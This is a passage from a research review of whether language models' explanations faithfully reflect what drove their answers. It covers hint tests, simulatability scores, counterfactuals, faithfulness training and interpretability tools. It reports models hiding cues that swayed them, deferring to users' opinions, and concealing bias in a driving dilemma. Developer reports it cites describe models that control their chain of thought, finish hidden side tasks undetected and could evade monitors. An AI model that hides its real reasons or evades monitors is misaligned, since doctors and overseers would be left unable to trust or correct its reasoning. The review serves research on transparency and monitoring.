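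The rescue rates are a weak basis for this conclusion. They include only the questions that a model first got wrong: 8 for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for ChatGPT, where it ran from −54 to −2 percentage points. The interpretation is also questionable, because if removing a cited passage turns a wrong answer into a correct one, the passage did affect the answer. In that case, the explanation correctly cited the evidence that misled the model.

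### A cue that had no effect

Afolabi and colleagues found no sign that the models they tested were swayed by a pattern that had misled older ones. They showed each model three solved questions whose correct answer was always option B, followed by a new question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than when the correct options in the examples varied.

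None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but position had not influenced the models' choices. Young's sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the target always came first, also had little effect, influencing only 186 answers across all 12 models. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may resist this kind of cue better, or that MedQA questions are too straightforward for it to matter.

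They also had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. The doctors gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy and Gemini 3.49, while the laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. Neither set of ratings measures faithfulness.

### Other tests with medical questions

Results were more varied in a larger medical hint test, *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which put 1,804 questions to seven models with seven kinds of hint. Scores for acknowledging the hint averaged below 10% when it came as structured data or as the model's own earlier answer. GPT-4o resisted misleading hints better than the open-weight models but scored only about 20–30% for acknowledging them. Resisting hints and disclosing them therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a hospital would have to test for both.

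A model's disclosure rate on one test does not carry over to another. QwQ-32B acknowledged hints most often in Ji and colleagues' test, with scores of up to 84%, but came second to last of the 12 models in *Lie to Me*. The tests used different questions, hints and graders. Ji and colleagues' published formula also divides by all questions instead of only those where the model followed the hint, which makes their scores hard to compare with those from other studies.

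The question itself can also sway a model's answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". The patient's details stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis from them should have rejected the remaining options. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 38.2, from 81% to 43%.

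Bedi and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on familiar patterns, but part of it may occur because ruling out every option is harder than recognising a correct one. They did not examine the models' explanations. Still, if seeing the right answer in the list helped a model choose it, an explanation that mentions only the patient's symptoms omits part of the reason for the choice, and that part would be absent with real patients, who do not come with a list of options.

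### Can an explanation omit a hint and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava agree that models often fail to mention hints, but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. They repeated the usual test on three small models. When a hint influenced an answer, the chain of thought failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then asked whether those chains of thought had still contributed to the answers.

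In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's entire chain of thought with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the chain must have mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% in one.

Another experiment separated two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. It can act directly, as part of the question, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a certain question and a certain chain:

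direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

The "hinted chain" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect clearly differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. A chain that never mentioned the professor could therefore carry part of the hint's influence, even when the model read it alongside a question with no hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such chains are not purely after-the-fact justifications.

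This is good evidence that the text had some effect on the answer, but the text may still leave out what swayed the model. Suppose a diagnosis in a referral letter leads a model to write an argument for it, and the argument then leads to the answer. Because the argument is a cause of the answer, it meets one of the conditions for faithfulness that Barez and colleagues set out. It fails another because it doesn't disclose a critical factor, so the doctor still doesn't know that the model started from the letter.

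To test their argument that many omissions are only compression, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. If c of the n responses that followed the hint mention it, the estimate for one question is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint and 16 explanations, the small model Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was a data tag or a mark beside the correct option, extra attempts made little difference.

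The 90% is less reassuring than it looks because patients and doctors usually read only one explanation, while the estimate rises with k whenever at least one response mentions the hint. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 90% of the time. The difference between the hints is more informative because it suggests these models could report a professor's advice but hardly ever a data tag. An auditor who suspects a particular influence might therefore learn something by asking for the explanation many times.

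Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots experiment, and another that made the model being tested unlearn single reasoning steps, on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They claim only that omitting the hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful.

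Much of the dispute is about the word "faithful". Both sides accept that a hint can change an answer without appearing in the explanation, and this matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

### What a hint test can establish

A hint test can show that an explanation left out something that changed the answer. A few well-controlled cases of such omissions are enough to disprove the claim that a model always discloses what influenced it. The test cannot show whether the other reasons in the explanation are true or false, even when the explanation mentions the hint.

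A disclosure rate does not predict how often a model will hide an influence in everyday use. The tests use blunt hints and exam questions, whereas a patient's sex or the tone of a doctor's note may affect an answer more subtly. Developers could also train a model to mention the kinds of hint that researchers test without making it more open about other influences. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a focus on hint tests would encourage this.

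The rate also leaves out how often the model follows hints in the first place. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, combine the two:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

For the wrong hints in Afolabi and colleagues' test, this measure gives 39 answers in 100 for Claude, 74 for ChatGPT and 85 for Gemini. A model that rarely followed hints could score well even if it never disclosed them.

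### Do newer models still follow hints?

The answer depends on the cue. The commercial models from 2025 ignored the position of the answers but followed a cue that plainly stated the wrong answer. Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model received signs that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material the model had apparently retrieved with a software tool. It either summarized the preference plainly or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

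Depending on the condition, 43–58% of the answers matched the cue. This is limited evidence of influence, because each scenario had two opposing sides and the researchers tested cues for both, so a model that ignored the cue and always took a side would match it half the time. To reduce this problem, they counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. The clearest evidence that cues influenced answers is that some chains of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

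The differences in disclosure are clearer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The gap between cues in the message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

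Security assistants receive most of their evidence through tools, as logs, emails and alerts. An attacker trying to influence one would probably plant text in that evidence. The models in this experiment were least likely to disclose what had swayed them when it came through a tool. Gema and colleagues tested political and ethical preferences, not false evidence about an intrusion, so the size of the effect in security work is unknown. None of these experiments included the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

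## Do a model's explanations predict its other decisions, and can training improve them?

A hint test checks only whether an explanation mentions one planted influence. Researchers can test the explanation as a whole by using it to predict the model's other decisions. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the reason. If age decided the case, the model should answer differently for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Someone who has read the explanation can predict this, and researchers can check the prediction by running the model on the younger patient.

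Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions. It doesn't require the model to have good judgement. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses simulatability as a training goal, gives the hypothetical example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This rule is poor because it blocks harmless history questions and allows dangerous requests that avoid the word. But if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can predict where the model will fail.

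### How much do explanations help?

An observer can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation, so raw accuracy gives the explanation too much credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the observer's remaining error the explanation removes. They call this Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

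If an observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanations and 80% with them, accuracy rises by 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means that every prediction made with the explanations was correct, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

The related questions have to be close to the original. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. An observer can't predict from this explanation alone whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of the bill's weight. Software that generates related questions by altering the text can also produce descriptions of patients that make no medical sense.

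Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by pairing existing records. They used seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, usually yes or no. The model answered and explained its answer. They then gave it a similar record, which in most datasets differed in no more than two details. Five other language models tried to predict the second answer, once from the first question and answer alone and once with the explanation as well.

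The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and the table gives the results for six of the models. The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
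| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predict every model's other decisions, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but among the commercial models neither size nor extra reasoning effort made a clear difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation in the final answer improved predictions more than the full chain of thought did. The chains were over five times as long, which may have made the relevant reasons harder to find. In Young's hint tests, by contrast, the reasoning text revealed far more than the answer did. An auditor looking for one suspected influence may therefore need the full reasoning, while the shorter explanation may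 be more useful for predicting the model's general behaviour.

The average NSG ranged from 42.8% on the diabetes records to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its decisions better without its explanations.

The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. The two strongest predictors were right 78–79% of the time without an explanation and gained about 5 percentage points with one. The other three started at 65–68% and gained 11–12 points. The difference remains after normalization, with an NSG of about 23–24% for the stronger pair and 33–36% for the others. No people took part as predictors, so the benefit to a doctor is unknown.

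Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% of the time with it. Any confident justification might lead predictors to expect the same answer, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

### Do models know anything special about themselves?

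To test this possibility, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced an NSG of 28.0–33.2%, compared with 30.2–35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations had an advantage in every family, from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, and all the 95% intervals excluded zero.

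In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the researchers changed the record to show longer service and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted these answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

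A model's own explanation helps an observer predict its other decisions slightly better than another model's explanation does. The other model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because the details of a case tend to affect different models' decisions in similar ways. An observer could therefore get most of the benefit from the explanation of any capable model that reached the same answer.

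Even a small advantage is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a model explains itself without any access to the process behind its answer. Some of the advantage may come from the model's written reasoning, which other models could not see, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they do not write such reasoning before answering. In a summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to report on their own internal processes, or may simply have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

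### When explanations mislead

Among the ten models with reported figures, all five predictors were wrong in 6–15% of cases after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is slightly too strong because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

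Others fit the label well. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Its explanation did not mention gender.

In the breast cancer data, the models had to predict whether the cancer would return. Radiation therapy was the detail most closely tied to misleading explanations. When the two patients differed in whether they had received it, all five predictors were wrong 1.83 times as often as when they did not. One possible reason is that radiation therapy lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors often give it to patients whose risk is higher. An explanation that mentions the treatment may therefore leave unclear whether the model took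 it as a sign of higher or lower risk. The degree of malignancy influenced the models' answers most, but was not linked to more misleading explanations.

In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing complicated judgements rather than an attempt to hide social bias. This finding is an average, so a model could still conceal bias in a minority of cases, as in the car dilemma.

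### Could chance explain the failures?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on changing the input can measure faithfulness in language models. The same model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. If a model answers differently for a second patient, the cause may be chance or punctuation rather than a factor the explanation should have mentioned.

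Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by asking two models the same questions many times. An ideal observer who always predicted a model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The NSG for the models' own explanations was 35.6% and 34.9%, respectively. Chance therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

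This answers only part of the objection. The ideal observer knows the usual answer to each question exactly as worded, so an answer that depends on a comma counts as predictable, even though no sensible explanation would mention the comma. Mayne and colleagues varied the role they gave Qwen3-32B on three datasets, for example from "medical diagnosis assistant" to "cardiologist", and its NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. The average seems stable, but individual answers may still depend on wording.

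### What a good average leaves out

The main results come from two-way choices about structured records, but doctors and security analysts work with long notes and logs and often need more than a yes-or-no answer. On short written stories about social stereotypes, the NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Applying the measure to free-text answers remains an open problem. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not be enough for safety-critical uses, which can require evidence about the worst case.

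Predictable answers can also be wrong. Across the study, models' high-confidence answers were correct only 57% of the time, about the same as their medium-confidence answers. But for the commercial models, high-confidence explanations were more useful for prediction. Those from Claude Opus 4.5 improved predictor accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 for its medium-confidence explanations. A commercial model's high confidence may therefore be a better sign that its explanation is informative than that its diagnosis is right.

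In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath set a harder test by checking whether an explanation contains enough to determine the answer. They had a model explain an answer, write other inputs that fit the same explanation, and then answer those. If the explanation were sufficient, the new answers would match the original. They found that explanations were insufficient even though the model had written the new inputs itself, and that larger and more accurate models did no better.

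This is compatible with a positive NSG, since an explanation that removes a third of an observer's errors leaves the other two-thirds. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an explanation that doesn't fully determine the output can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. A hospital therefore cannot assume explanations will work as well for its own patients as they did for another hospital's.

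### Asking what would have changed the answer

Users can also ask a model for a counterfactual self-explanation, which describes a change to the case that would have changed the answer. For example, triage software might report that it would have rated a patient's case urgent if her temperature had been above 39 °C. People affected by a decision need this kind of information, and it is easy to check by changing the temperature and running the model again. The counterfactual is valid if the rating changes to urgent.

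Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested counterfactual explanations from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The suggested changes did not always alter the model's answer. A model normally writes a counterfactual without testing it, so it may describe a change that would usually matter in similar cases, whether or not that change would alter the model's own answer. Similarly, explanations that picked out important words from the input largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. The researchers describe these explanations as the model's "guess" based on its training data.

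A counterfactual can also be valid but uninformative because it changes too much. If the software decides that a woman with a mild cough can wait, replacing her with a man in cardiac arrest will change the answer, but she won't learn how close she was to the threshold.

Randl and colleagues find valid counterfactuals by having the model write many varied ones, running each through the model, and keeping only those that change the answer. They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts this takes. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, seven attempts would produce at least one valid counterfactual about 92% of the time. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer.

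The result is reliable because software has tested it on the model, so it doesn't depend on the model understanding itself. But it identifies only one change that would have altered the model's answer, and others might have worked too. A careful auditor would also repeat the check, in case the answer changed by chance.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Researchers can use the same kind of check to train a model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its answer. Their method has four steps:

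1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or phrase into the question, ask again and note whether the answer changes.
3. Give the model its new answer and have it write an explanation.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the answer changed and the explanation mentions the insertion, or if neither happened. Otherwise, give 0.

In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer that he wanted to help, but change its answer to say he wanted to take credit when the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". It then earns the reward only if its explanation mentions the secrecy. Insertions like this changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time.

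Cheah and colleagues measured success as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. With random inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. For inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they report 0.664 and 0.607. They give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

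That other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words. But this ability didn't reliably carry over to their explanations, which often left out the insertion's influence or denied it.

The improvement in explanations carried over to new sets of questions, but mostly not to new kinds of influence. After training only on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions. The same training did not improve Qwen's explanations on opinions, and training on opinions did not improve either model's explanations on random words.

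Cheah and colleagues recorded before training which insertions were influential, but training can change a model's answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers shifting to match the old records. The models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence. Shorter explanations contain fewer false mentions but may leave out context that a reader needs.

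### Training models to be predictable

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, and used simulatability as the reward. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the answer would have been without a cue in the prompt. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads to a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

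They scored the models with a formula that penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31–48 points on four datasets. On one of them, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the second model's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training the smaller gpt-oss-20b on general-knowledge questions with cues raised its score by 28–47 points on three other datasets, including MedQA, a set of medical questions.

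In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified agreeing by calling the act minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered that it wasn't. The training made the model more open about deferring to the user but didn't make it defer less. Such a model could still copy a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter, but its explanation would show the doctor that it had deferred to the letter.

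The gains were much smaller on general counterfactuals, such as similar questions about different things or questions with "most" changed to "least", where predictions improved by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on either cues or general counterfactuals did not improve performance on the other. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's warning about focusing on hint tests.

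Training also only slightly improved the score for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. That score rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. This could matter in medicine, where notes often record what a doctor has ruled out.

### Can a better prompt do the same?

Prompting helped less than training in Hase and Potts's experiments. They told Qwen3-235B to give an exhaustive account of its reasoning, to follow a definition of faithfulness, or to write reasoning that would pass the prediction test, which the prompt described. Describing the test worked well compared with the other prompts, but even the best prompt scored 25 points below training. Increasing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b made almost no difference.

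McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, studied prompting on medical questions. They used Matton and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, the correlation between the facts that affect a model's answers and those that its explanations cite. Without example questions in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.169 on MedQA, Llama 70B 0.217 and Llama 8B 0.286. Their accuracies were 92%, 78% and 44% respectively, so the more accurate of these models had less faithful explanations.

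The medical results in McMillan and colleagues' study are too uncertain to support their conclusion that prompting strongly affects faithfulness. These results come from only 20 test questions, and 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had a 90% interval that included zero. Asking for an explanation after the answer gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score, 0.063, and Llama 8B its highest, 0.418, so a hospital could not use these results to choose a prompt for another model.

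They also compared Llama models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often includes human feedback. The score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the 70B model and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the 8B model, though the intervals overlap. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from each training stage. Its NSG generally rose during the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

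These results are evidence against the idea that rewarding responses people like always makes explanations less faithful. But McMillan and colleagues note that tuned models may score better partly because they follow the test's instructions more consistently, rather than because their explanations match their decisions.

### What developers report about their own models

Mayne and colleagues designed NSG partly because they think hint tests no longer work on leading models, which increasingly ignore the hints. They overstate the problem, since the commercial chatbots that Afolabi and colleagues tested usually followed plainly worded hints. But at least one developer has had the same difficulty. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning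 faithfulness".

The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no evaluation devoted to reasoning faithfulness, but it does list a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its chain of thought and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

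Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concludes that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although its evidence comes largely from tests where it told the model to evade them.

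These evaluations mainly concern models that conceal what they are doing, but a clinician is more likely to face a model that has no reason to hide anything and still gives an incomplete account. Mayne and colleagues consider it an important open question how these two situations are related, so a developer's monitorability results are a poor guide to how far a doctor can rely on an explanation. For a healthcare system, they suggest having a language model write counterfactuals for that use and measuring NSG on them, which would let a hospital test for the failures that worry it most.

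## Can examining the inside of a model supply the missing explanation?

Measures such as NSG show how far readers can rely on a model's explanation of its own answer, but they do not provide a better explanation when the model's is wrong. Researchers have tried to find one without asking the model. Some methods measure how the answer depends on each part of the input. Others study activations, the numbers that the network computes between the prompt and the answer.

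### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the answer. The tool SHAP bases these numbers on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

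Suppose triage software reads a note that may contain two findings, and gives these probabilities that the case is urgent:

| Findings in the note | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Headache only | 20% |
| High blood pressure only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

The blood pressure raises the probability from 10% to 40% if it is added first, a change of 30 points, and from 20% to 90% if it is added after the headache, a change of 70. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 50 points. The headache adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values add up to 80 points, the difference between the probability for the empty note and the probability for the full one.

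Blood pressure alone adds 30 points, and headache alone adds 10. The other 40 appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally between the two findings. A doctor would want to know that half of the effect came from the combination, but cannot tell this from "blood pressure 50, headache 30".

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, because each extra feature doubles the number of versions to test. Twenty findings give more than a million versions, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. The software also needs a way to represent a missing finding, and a note with the blood pressure deleted may be unlike anything a doctor would write.

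Mesinovic and colleagues note that Shapley values are popular in clinical AI, where they are often used with models built from many decision trees. They consider attribution methods inadequate for language models, which are more complex and can answer the same input differently each time. Repeating every query and averaging the results would address the randomness but require more computation. Long outputs are a harder problem because an attribution explains one number, such as the probability of the word "urgent", while a treatment plan contains hundreds of tokens that may each depend on different parts of the note.

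### Where the network collects information

An attention map displays the weights that self-attention gives to the earlier tokens, usually as shading over the text. If a layer gives "162/98" most of the weight when processing the token before "urgent", that layer took most of its information from the blood pressure. The map does not show what the information was or whether later layers used it. A large model also produces hundreds or thousands of these maps for each token, because it has many layers and each calculates several sets of weights in parallel.

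An accurate map can still highlight text that doesn't help a reader understand the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku often stores important information on punctuation and line breaks. When it wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were already active at the line break before the second line. A map linking "rabbit" to the line break would be correct but would tell a reader nothing about the rhyme. In a clinical note, a map could similarly highlight the full stop after a test result.

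### Probes find what researchers look for

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model. The probes were almost perfect when tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including some that used unfamiliar tricks to get around a model's safety training and others that looked harmful but only asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals.

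Probes are attractive for monitoring because they add very little computation. But a probe can detect only a property that someone has thought of and collected examples of, and it may learn the wrong property. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets and differed in, for example, how often they ended in brackets. The researchers had to remove such differences so that the probes would not rely on them. As Lyu and colleagues warned, even an accurate probe does not show that the model used the information the probe detects.

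### Sparse autoencoders and the case against them

Researchers who don't know what to look for could try reading individual neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of features from a large learned dictionary:

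activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed list of numbers, and each a is that feature's strength in this activation. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. They then read texts in which a feature is active and label the feature, for example as "pregnancy".

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, a probe built from a few SAE features should ignore accidental details and work better on new data. It did worse than the ordinary probes. A probe with a single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features were enough for the training examples and similar prompts, but the probe did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

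Ordinary probes also did worse on new data when trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information, which is a serious flaw in a tool for explaining decisions because the lost information may have determined the answer.

The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions. They also found that simpler methods could match SAEs even at spotting faults in datasets, the one task where Smith and colleagues had found SAEs helpful. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong, simple method to compare SAEs against.

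SAEs still have defenders. Smith and colleagues themselves expect them to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as "a valuable tool". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more generally to judging interpretability by performance on chosen safety tasks. That objection has some force for basic research, which may prove useful in ways nobody can predict, but much less for an assessor, who has to know whether a tool detects dangerous behaviour better than a simpler one.

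### Tracing a diagnosis

An SAE gives a list of active features without showing how they led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried to recover those connections with attribution graphs, the method behind the addition example. It has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original neurons.
2. Run it on one prompt, and add "error nodes" to make up for any difference from the original model's activations.
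3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the next token, and drop the weak connections.
4. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
5. Suppress a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In their main medical example, a 32-year-old woman is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

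The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for the condition were active inside the model. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features, while the other findings had weaker effects. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause such pain, were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features activated features for its further symptoms, including the two most likely answers.

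The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms also became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders. This is much better evidence than a probe can provide, because suppressing the features changed the answer.

The model had also written that the case "strongly suggests preeclampsia", so its stated diagnosis matched its internal one. The graph also showed that pregnancy had the most influence and that the model had represented a competing diagnosis.

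In another of their cases, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. Its stated reason was that chest pain could indicate acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, and would change the diagnostic approach. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect, but the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses, so they could neither confirm nor refute its explanation.

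### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful examples, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. The medical cases had textbook symptoms, so the success rate could well be lower for confusing cases, where a doctor most wants an explanation.

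Nobody can interpret the error nodes, which may contain part of the reason for an answer. The method also copies the original model's attention weights without explaining them, so a graph cannot show why the model took information from one finding rather than another. Suppressing features is also an imperfect check. In experiments on how the model recognises names, the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

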